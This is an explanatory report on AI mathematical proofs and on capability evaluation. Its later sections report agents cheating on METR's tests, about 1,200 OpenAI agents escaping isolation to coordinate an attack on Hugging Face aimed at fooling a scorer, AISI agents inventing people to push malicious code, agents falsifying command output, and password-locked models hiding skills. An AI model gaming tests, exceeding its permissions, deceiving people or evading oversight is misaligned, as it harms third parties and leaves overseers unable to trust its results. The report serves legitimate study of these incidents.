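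### Navier–Stokes and ten thousand agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations allow a smooth flow to reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call *blowup*. A much simpler equation shows how this can happen. If a quantity starts at 1 and always grows at a rate equal to its own square, then at time t it equals 1/(1 − t). It reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9, and has no finite value at t = 1. In a fluid, viscosity works against such growth, and it is very hard to prove whether it is enough to prevent blowup.

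In September 2026, OpenAI reported a proof that blowup can occur in three dimensions when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Sunehag reports that about 10,000 agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced some 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, or about 13 million tokens per agent. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* gives the reported cost as $15 million.

Others had made progress on the problem before the agents. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on it for a year. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster posted their results on related equations. Their work built on a programme that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started, according to a *Computational Complexity* post reproduced on bubbles.town.

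Rumours of progress at Anthropic also affected OpenAI's choice of problem. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, a cryptic post by Alpöge on 31 August led people at OpenAI to suspect that Anthropic had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI started its own large effort the next day. Such a rumour can suggest which problem a large amount of computing might solve, though it doesn't supply a proof.

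OpenAI's agents may have used ideas from the earlier human programme, as Buckmaster and Alpöge did. If so, their achievement was to carry through a known approach. No one had written out the proof for them, so it meets the condition of origin at least in its details, but the case for novelty is weaker than for the unit distance problem.

Both teams relied on *Lean*, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. OpenAI translated its result fully into Lean. Buckmaster held back one of his results because its Lean verification had not finished. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observes that mathematicians can now also use Lean as a time stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written it up in a form that people can follow.

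Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, had questioned the value of such results days before OpenAI's announcement. According to Sunehag, Tao argued that mathematicians work on famous problems mainly as a proxy for developing understanding and insight. If an autonomous system solves one with enormous computing resources and its process isn't public, he argued, mathematicians get the answer without the insight, and the solution adds almost no value.

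The argument is strongest where most people already believed the answer, since a bare confirmation tells them little. Its weak point is the assumption that insight must come with the solution, because people can also extract it afterwards. One paper, posted the day after OpenAI's release, used a language model to inspect the Lean code and built on the blowup theorem to prove a further result. That shows the theorem was useful, although people can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Another paper explained part of OpenAI's construction more simply and clarified how its core works, which comes closer to what Tao wants from mathematics.

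Alpöge and Buckmaster returned to the problem on 20 November with a 79-page paper that claims blowup without any outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls this result stronger than OpenAI's. However, the proof depends on a numerical certificate, and Hindustan Times reported a few days later that the certificate had not been released.

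### Hundreds of proofs in October

In early October, OpenAI published hundreds of further results at once. One of them allows a fairer test of Tao's argument, because mathematicians have had time to work on it. It concerns *L-functions*, which encode how prime numbers interact with other numbers, much as the zeta function encodes the primes themselves. The places where an L-function equals zero limit how irregular the primes can be. A *Landau–Siegel zero* is a hypothetical zero at a real number very close to 1. If one existed, it would imply, among other strange consequences, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, like 11 and 13.

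OpenAI's release contained a claimed proof that such zeros do not exist and a proof of the *generalized quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, which also rules them out. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that mathematicians soon began to post simpler and simpler proofs of the Landau–Siegel result. Ben Green of the University of Oxford produced one through conversations with OpenAI's Astra, and wrote that "no human originality is claimed". Tao called this version particularly elegant. Others used Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to simplify it further. Barreto got it down to three pages, which he said was a result of aiming for more elementary tools.

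This is good evidence that an AI proof can contain ideas people can reuse, even if the first version is hard to read. Bryce Kerr, who wrote another new proof, generally asks an AI to explain the main ideas of AI papers rather than reading them directly. He then fills in the details himself and asks it questions when he gets stuck.

The simplified proofs are also relevant to the condition of control. Astra helped rework a long argument into a better one, which requires more than finding one that happens to pass a check. But people decided what counted as simpler and chose which version to pursue.

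### Alpöge, Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how regularly the primes are distributed. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard formula estimates 78,628. The error is 130, well below 1,000, the square root of one million. If the hypothesis is true, the error for primes below any number x stays close to the scale of √x, apart from a slowly growing factor. The size of the error depends on the zeros of the zeta function. A zero with real part β contributes an error of about x^β, so a zero with real part 0.7 would permit errors on the scale of 16,000 for primes below one million. The hypothesis says that all zeros except the trivial ones have a real part of exactly 1/2.

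On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof in a four-page note, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge wrote that he had found it "working with Claude". By his account, he chose the approach. He had a toy problem in which two ideas worked together, and he guided Claude to a similar situation for the real problem. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me".

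The starting point was a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement for a simpler mathematical system that resembles the whole numbers. To limit how many solutions an equation can have, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has each solution as a root many times. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repetitions, so if every solution is a root 50 times, there can be at most 20 solutions. Derivatives show which roots are repeated. For example, (x − 3)² and its derivative are both zero at x = 3. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so the method doesn't apply to them directly.

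Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeated roots with a chain of *theta lifts*, a known construction that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting the length of the chain, which should be about √X lifts for a sum over the primes up to X, or about 1,000 lifts for the primes up to one million. He wrote that Claude made tens of such contributions and chose this one as an example that would astonish other mathematicians.

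*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains that the chains help to show that certain weighted sums over the primes stay below x^(1/2+9ε) throughout long stretches of the number line, where ε can be as small as one likes. A zero with a real part above 1/2 would violate this bound. Because zeros come in pairs whose real parts are symmetric around 1/2, there can be none with a real part below 1/2 either. These last two steps are well understood, and the difficulty is in proving the bound.

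In a footnote, Alpöge said he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. He based his description of them on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense", Hindustan Times reported. He therefore cannot fully vouch for his account of how the proof works, though he can say who proposed which idea.

Even on that point, Alpöge's account is the only evidence. He has not revealed his prompts or how much computing power he used, and as an Anthropic employee he has an interest in Claude's reputation. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, which fits Alpöge's description. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes the comparison from the *New York Times*. An earlier attempt to have Claude resolve the hypothesis also suggests that direction mattered. According to Anthropic, Claude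 failed, but its work led to a different, unplanned result. Alpöge may have had a stronger model the second time, so the difference can't be put down to his guidance alone.

Particular steps, such as the length of the chain, therefore meet the condition of origin, but the overall approach does not. Novelty is harder to judge. Tao had said in March that the hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The proof, as far as people have understood it so far, looks more like a new connection. Stepanov's argument, theta lifts and the other main tools were known, but using a chain that grows with √X to imitate repeated roots appears to be new. The connection also had recent precursors. Alpöge's own timeline starts on 6 October with an OpenAI announcement related to Stepanov's method, so Claude was building on the work of another company's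 AI as well as on human mathematics.

### What the checks established

Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, with about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. People can be confident that the proof is correct without reading it if they know both that the code proves its stated theorem and that this theorem is the Riemann hypothesis.

The second matters because a file could claim to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, but define a prime as any odd number. Lean would accept a proof of that statement, but the question about actual primes would still be open.

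The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) addressed both points on 21 November. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined carefully. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's final theorem is exactly that statement. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof itself. The communities declared "full confidence" that it is correct.

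*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, where Rubinstein is a mathematician.

| What could be wrong | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A step does not follow | Rubinstein ran all 175,187 modules through Lean's kernel, then ran a second, independently written one | No errors |
| The proof assumes something extra | Rubinstein listed the axioms behind the main theorems | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
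| The theorem is not the Riemann hypothesis | The Lean and Mathlib communities compared it with the vetted statement in Mathlib | Exact match |

Maier (2026) noted in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that some of the longest checks were still running on 22 November. Those checks matter less now because Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a proof of the same results in about 76,000 lines on 25 November, along with a more readable one in about 300,000. They wrote both with Claude's help. Rubinstein checked the compact version and again found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). An error in the logic is now very unlikely. Maier points out that the proof also covers a generalized form of the hypothesis, but only for Dirichlet L-functions and not for all the families to which people apply that name.

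The original length is a poor measure of how hard the argument is. Alpöge admitted the code was "full of garbage", and he later said his claim of a written version with more than 250,000 pages had been a joke. Formal proofs can be very long even when the argument is readable. According to Lean's project news, people and AI together produced a formal version of the unit distance result that runs to 1.2 million lines.

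### Finding out why the proof works

Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so Tao's argument applies especially strongly to this proof. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that the purpose of mathematics is to ask why and that the proof doesn't answer that question at all, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. James Maynard of Oxford agreed that people had wanted to know why the hypothesis was true, but thought the proof might rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understood it.

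The number theorist Frank Calegari defended Alpöge using Daniel Litt's image of a library that contains every possible book. Alpöge had found the volume with the proof and taken it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the usual sense. The image separates finding a proof from understanding it, but it understates how hard the search is. Almost every book in such a library is nonsense, so finding the right one requires a very good way of choosing where to look. Alpöge and Claude had such a method between them, although neither has explained it.

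Several people are now trying to turn the code into mathematics that others can read. Rubinstein's guide, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which rests on 13 hypotheses that the guide does not prove outright and partly takes from the Lean code. Holtz (2026) gives a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, building on Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide, but she states that she does not derive the crucial arithmetic bound. By early December, people could explain how the hypothesis follows from the hardest part of the proof, but that part was still largely in code.

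Two much longer attempts to reconstruct the proof in ordinary mathematical language run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, AI played a large part in preparing them, and no independent person had reviewed them in full by the beginning of December.

Claude helped cut the code by more than 99% within five days, which is strong evidence that it can revise an argument while preserving what the argument proves. Lean helped a great deal by rejecting any change that broke the proof. Claude did much worse at describing the proof in words. Alpöge called its attempt an "unreadable travesty", and Lean cannot check whether an explanation makes sense to a reader.

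A general method should also work for other functions. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced an extension to the zeta functions of certain larger number systems. The new code passes its checks but takes three outside theorems as axioms. When *Root.cz* reported on it, someone still had to confirm that those axioms match the theorems in the literature.

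## Methods that agents used without being asked

In mathematics, any valid proof is acceptable, even if a system finds it by an unexpected route. For most other tasks, people have expectations about how the work should be done, and they don't always write these down. In *specification gaming*, a system satisfies its objective as literally specified, but in a way its designers did not intend. AI companies often call this *reward hacking* when it earns a reward in training or a good score on a test.

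The accidental radio in Boden's account is an early example of specification gaming. The designers wanted an oscillator, but the evolutionary program produced a radio that picked up a signal from a nearby monitor, which can pass for an oscillator's output. The radio meets the condition of origin because nobody designed it or asked for it. The program had no radios to copy, but people had been building them for about a century, so a language model that used the same method could have read about it. Specification gaming is therefore evidence of origin but not necessarily of novelty, since a method that the designers did not intend may already be well known.

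OpenAI describes two recent cases from training. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original code, though it could compare its program's outputs with the library's. It used a flaw to access the library's code and copied the code into its answer. The copy earned a reward, which made such behaviour more likely. In the other, an agent had to give a post on a test website a particular time stamp, but the website had no function for setting the time. The agent gained administrator rights and used them to change it. OpenAI admits that the boundary of acceptable behaviour is difficult to draw, because people often want a capable agent to find shortcuts.

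### One model, three time horizons

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into this difficulty in June when it tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test contains over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

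METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests were, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depends mainly on how METR treats these runs:

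| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three as intended, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the cheating runs are excluded. Depending on how cheating is counted, the same ten runs could put the model's time horizon below, above or at 20 hours.

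Counting runs with cheating as failures shows how well the model works within the rules, but it may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have managed without one. Counting them as successes gives credit for skill at finding hidden answers, which isn't the skill the task was supposed to test. Leaving them out would be fair only if cheating were unrelated to difficulty. If a model mostly cheats on tasks it can't solve, leaving those runs out removes mostly failures and makes the model look better than it is. It also left METR without any data for several of the most informative long tasks, which made the confidence interval extremely wide.

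METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. It also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

### The Hugging Face incident

A month later, OpenAI ran a much larger test in which agents used methods that nobody had planned for. In its benchmark, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a test program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet.

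According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared internal service. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

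Many of the agents were working on tasks that they could not solve as intended. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Each of these tasks was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as each of the others. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve by the specified route, which is more than the 22% that no model has answered correctly. If that estimate is right, models have passed some of the impossible tasks by other routes.

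In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR later concluded that they seemed mainly interested in how the automatic scorer worked. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but after reading the benchmark's paper they inferred that the scorer would check how they had obtained them, and the attack was part of a plan based on that inference. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so they could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

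METR inferred the agents' motives from what they wrote as they worked. It had an AI model sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, but 89 were also interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records were for about 30. METR did not have time to check this classification carefully, and OpenAI's own report still says that the agents were looking for solutions online. But most of the board's activity in the two days before the attack concerned ways to fool the scorer, which supports METR's reading.

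### How the agents worked together

Some of what happened on the message board looks like an analytical method in the ordinary sense. The agents' working environments sometimes reset without warning, and one agent asked the others why. An early theory was that memory errors caused the resets, but the group dropped it after others reported resets when little memory was in use. One agent then predicted the next wave of resets from very little data and was wrong. Another eventually built a monitoring system that recorded exactly when a reset happened and could help distinguish between competing explanations. METR's impression is that the system revealed a minor detail of how the resets worked.

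Without being asked, the agents proposed an explanation, gave it up when the evidence went against it, and designed a better test, which is much of what the condition of control requires. The agent that started the board also gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer then assigned work to hundreds of others. METR believes that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. In some experiments, agents ruined their own chances of passing in order to get information for the others.

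The group also worked badly at times. Agents overwrote one another's work, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a plan before going ahead. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. But at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The July message board had precedents. Agents had left notes for one another during training in May, and the internal model was in training while an earlier board existed. OpenAI cleared that board on 6 July and restarted the tests the next day. Within about a day, agents were communicating again by a different technique. OpenAI attributes this partly to training with an official collaboration tool and partly to rewards that had reinforced improvised communication in a few cases. So the habit carried over to new circumstances without anyone specifying it, though the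 agents in July may have been repeating something that reward training had already strengthened.

### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered similar behaviour in its own tests on 28 July and published its findings in August. AISI's *Incident Report* is more useful than the Hugging Face reports for judging how common such behaviour is, because it gives the total number of runs. Seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge in simulated networks, with access to the open internet. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused.

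| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The behaviour was very uneven, but the percentages are only a rough guide to how the models differ. The five other models averaged about nine runs each, and a model that acted this way in 10% of its runs would have a 39% chance of not doing so in any of nine runs. The Mythos 5 runs were also not independent. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and it left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used.

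AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. AISI can't say whether or when the agents recognised that their targets were real.

### New methods, old techniques and faulty tests

AISI calls the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new". It was new for AI agents, but people have long used false identities to win trust, and cryptography textbooks describe the standard forms of digital signature. The strongest evidence of novelty is the software flaws that agents discovered in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI says that several of these were previously unknown, so the agents could not have copied them from any text, but the methods of searching for such flaws are well documented. As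 with the unit distance proof, the agents seem to have applied known tools to get a new result.

Faulty tests were a major factor in when the behaviour occurred. Agents with unsolvable tasks had a reason to look elsewhere for a solution, and OpenAI found that they were more likely to use the message board the longer they were allowed to work. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI also found that its models could become more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym when run with its customers' harness and system prompt. OpenAI does not report the original rate, so this could mean a fall from 50% to below 0.5% or from 1% to below 0.01%. It also changed the harness and the prompt together, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

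But a faulty test cannot be the whole explanation, because some of AISI's agents went beyond their task even when they had the instructions they needed to solve it. An impossible task may also explain why an agent looks for another route, but not why it can find one. The most likely explanation combines all three readings: the tests gave agents a reason to search, the agents mostly used techniques that people already knew, and some of their discoveries and combinations of techniques were new.

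Many agents also recognised that they were going beyond their task. METR found that they often said so in their reasoning, though this rarely changed what they did. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But another agent refused to join the attack, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from a hacked system and ask for access. An agent that can describe its method accurately and identify it as unauthorised may still use it. The condition of control concerns what a system can do with its method, so a system can meet it and still go beyond its instructions.

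### What incident reports leave out

Investigators start from cases that somebody noticed, so it is hard to say how common the behaviour is. METR's main set of transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the message board. Of the 533 agents that had been active there for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined the attack. Those agents were a small share of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. If the total was 20,000, only 6% used the board and 3.5% took part in the attack.

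The transcripts are also an imperfect record. Agents had learned to falsify the output of their own commands, and METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts, though all the falsifications it found were small tests. The transcripts were so long that METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents, some of which ran on the same model.

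Without a control group, nobody can separate the effects of the impossible tasks, the message board, the large budgets and the model's training. OpenAI has published some evidence that agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that they had no permission to use during one of the training runs that contributed to the internal model, but outsiders have not checked this. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour that led to an incident. METR's own investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI had also cut off access to the internal model after the incident, so METR could not rerun the model's agents with solvable tasks or without a message board.

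## Predicting what a deployed system can do

OpenAI and AISI came across these unplanned methods while testing what their models could do. Engineers often don't need such tests for a programmed capability, because they can check the program against a specification. For example, a routine that adds binary numbers column by column receives two digits and a carry in each column. Each of these is 0 or 1, so a column has only eight possible inputs, and an engineer can check them all. If the routine handles each input correctly and passes the carry along, it will correctly add numbers of any length, including numbers nobody has tried.

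Nobody can list all the possible inputs of a language model, and most of the tasks people give it have no specification, so testers have to infer its abilities from a sample. A model that answers 300 test questions without an error may still fail about 1% of the time, because a model with that failure rate has a 5% chance of answering all 300 correctly. This estimate holds only for questions like those in the test. Yang and colleagues describe the reasoning behind ordinary software as deductive and the reasoning behind trained models as inductive.

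### What a failed test can prove

Testing a model on a single task can give the wrong answer about whether it has a capability. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* starts with this test, the simplest one, under which a model has the capability if it succeeds and lacks it if it fails. A success can be luck or a coincidence. If a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34, the model answers correctly by repeating 57, without adding. A model can also fail at a task it is capable of because of its prompt, its tools or the way the testers sampled its answers, just as an expert who can tell Ming vases from forgeries may misjudge one in a badly lit room.

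Harding and Sharadin therefore propose a conditional definition. A model has a capability if there are some circumstances in which it reliably succeeds at the task whenever it tries. A model is "trying" to do a task if its output is best explained as directed at that task rather than another, which implies no will or intention. If the task is addition and the question is 23 + 34, testers can check this by changing the question. The answer should change when 24 replaces 23, but not when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model that is only repeating 57 fails the first check. A model that answers 67 to 23 + 34 and 68 to 24 + 34, however the user phrases the questions, passes both checks, so it is trying to add even though it gets both sums wrong.

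Suppose a model is given 50 sums. It gets 30 right and 5 wrong, and replies to the other 15 without trying to solve them. It scores 60% overall, but 86% on the 35 sums it tried. Harding and Sharadin would discard the 15 non-attempts, using a check the testers had fixed in advance. Otherwise, testers could explain away every failure as a lack of trying. Harding and Sharadin also advise caution about a model that rarely tries, since a few successes are weak evidence of reliability.

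On this definition, testers can show that a model has a capability by finding one set of circumstances in which it reliably succeeds. To show that it lacks the capability, they would have to rule out every set of circumstances, including prompts and tools that nobody has thought of yet, and a failed test rules out only one. A single failed question is even weaker evidence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists ambiguous wording, random variation and faulty parsing of the answer as possible causes, and looks for weaknesses only in groups of similar questions.

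A model can also keep a capability that the product built on it never shows. If a perfect filter blocked every harmful answer, the product could not give one, but the model still could, and a thief who copied its weights could get such answers from it. The definition works less well for training. If a developer trained a model so thoroughly that no prompt could get it to try to write hate speech, most people would say that the model had lost the ability. But the definition may imply that the model still has it, because it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge the problem and suggest a possible amendment, under which the model must have some realistic chance of doing whatever would lead to success.

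### How much elicitation matters

A model's score can depend heavily on how it is tested. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot, according to figures cited in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026). A change of harness raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9%. Allowing many attempts, as pass@k does, can also make a weak model look strong. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) concludes that a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about a test configuration unless it specifies the elicitation.

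*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured one part of this gap under controlled conditions. The researchers, most of them at AISI, ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic with far more tokens than testers usually allow. The models could condense earlier work when it grew too long and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt.

| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Average gain in percentage points |
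|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The usual limits were adequate for three of the benchmarks and much too low for the other two. It would have been hard to guess which, because HealthBench has the smallest usual limit and its scores barely rose with a higher one. The gains behind the two large averages differed greatly between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems.

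A test with a fixed token limit probably underestimates models by more as they improve. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped benefiting from extra tokens fairly early, while most of the newer ones kept improving. In a related set of cybersecurity tasks, all ten models AISI had tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even that limit was too low to show the most they could do.

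The study gave models credit if any of their submitted answers was correct, which is more generous than most real use. On Humanity's Last Exam, submissions after the first added 25.2 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 points when they did not. Someone who uses a model to break into a computer can give it that kind of feedback, because each attempt either works or doesn't, but a student who asks for help with an essay can't.

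Published research lags further behind. Gringras and Salahshoor audited 4,766 papers, and *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* reports that the median paper fell 10.85 points short of the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Epoch AI has measured gains of 14 to 15 points a year for the best models since 2024, so this gap is about nine months of progress. A reader who takes such a paper as a description of current AI will underestimate what current AI can do, even if all the paper's numbers are correct.

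Larger claims about untapped performance need more care. *The Capability Frontier* (2026), subtitled "Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance", compares single models with the best performance users could get from a pool of 21. Its result concerns the benefit of choosing well among models and answers, not unused abilities in any one model.

Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do may learn more from a few long tasks than from hundreds of short ones. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends letting people step in when an obstacle, such as a CAPTCHA or a server failure, is unrelated to the ability being tested. People have time to do this when there are only a few tasks. The results are weak evidence of average performance, though, and the people who step in may help the model more than they intend.

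### Capabilities hidden on purpose

A small amount of further training can bring out more of a model's capabilities than prompting does, but testers normally can't tell how much that training misses, because they don't know everything the model can do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) solved this problem by hiding known capabilities. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. Then they tried to recover the hidden capabilities without the password.

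Some researchers count a capability as present if some reasonable prompt brings it out. If the task is to translate French words, it is reasonable to ask the model to act as a professional translator, but not to include a French–English dictionary in the prompt, because the dictionary would supply the capability.

Training on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance in programming or mathematics. Recovering it on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. When the researchers locked both programming and mathematics in one model, training on examples from one subject usually restored the other as well, even if each had its own password. Solutions from a mediocre model worked less well, even when the researchers used more of them.

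Without good examples, Greenblatt and colleagues used reinforcement learning, and the result depended on how well the locked model still performed. In programming, reinforcement learning recovered most of the skill. In mathematics, the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution, which left little for the training to reinforce. Sun and colleagues' model had the same difficulty with Manufactoria before they introduced partial credit.

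These experiments suggest that hidden skills are usually easy to recover if someone can demonstrate them. But the researchers had hidden the skills behind a simple rule, just after training the models to use them well. Skills that a model fails to show for other reasons may be harder to recover. In small models that learned to hide skills from the start of training, recovery took two to four times as many examples. The method is least reliable for abilities that exceed those of any available expert, because nobody can write good demonstrations of them. Developers of the strongest models most need to know about these abilities.

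Training a model to reveal an existing ability may also teach it a new one. Harding and Sharadin treat successful training as indirect evidence that the model already had the ability, and as stronger evidence the less training it needed. They propose measuring how hard a capability is to elicit by the amount of computing required.

### Sudden abilities and the length of a task

Even perfect elicitation would measure only the current model, and developers also have to plan for the next one. In 2022 there seemed to be a fundamental obstacle to predicting what that model could do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected many tasks on which small models performed no better than chance and large ones suddenly did well. Smaller versions of GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on one set of arithmetic problems, but accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion weights.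 The paper called such abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extending the trend from smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Arithmetic tests usually give credit only if every digit is right. When they instead scored answers by how far they were from the correct string of digits, GPT-3's scores rose smoothly with model size. Larger test sets also showed that models that had seemed to score zero got a small share of answers right.

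A long task has the same effect as strict scoring. Suppose a job has 50 steps, any mistake ruins it, and each new model is slightly more reliable at every step:

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 92% | 1.5% |
| 94% | 4.5% |
| 96% | 13% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |

The first column rises steadily, while the second stays near zero for several models and then rises sharply. A tester who gave the first model 100 attempts would have a 60% chance of seeing no successes, and might report that the model lacks the capability. The tester could have predicted the whole table by measuring performance on single steps.

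The jump is real for an employer who needs all 50 steps, because a model that finishes one job in 200 is useless and one that finishes three in five may not be. But Schaeffer and colleagues are right that such a jump need not be surprising. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) combines the two ideas by defining capability by probability of success. It sets one threshold below which success is practically impossible and another above which it is reliable, and treats the tasks in between as the frontier of a model's learning.

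The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and permanent. If the first model corrected half of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step would be 95%, and it would finish 7.7% of the jobs instead of 0.5%. A forecast based only on first attempts at each step would be too low by a factor of 15. The steps in many real tasks are also unclear.

Strict scoring doesn't explain every sudden jump in performance. In Nanda and colleagues' network trained on modular addition, a finer score for the answers would have given little warning of the jump, because the general procedure was visible only in the weights as it formed.

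### Forecasting the next model

Some forecasters avoid the problem by predicting a steadier quantity first. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) extended the trend in models' ratings from head-to-head comparisons, then estimated the benchmark scores that matched those ratings. It predicted that by early 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, and that agents with little elicitation would solve 54%. The best published results by then were just above 80%, so the forecast for the best agents was slightly too high.

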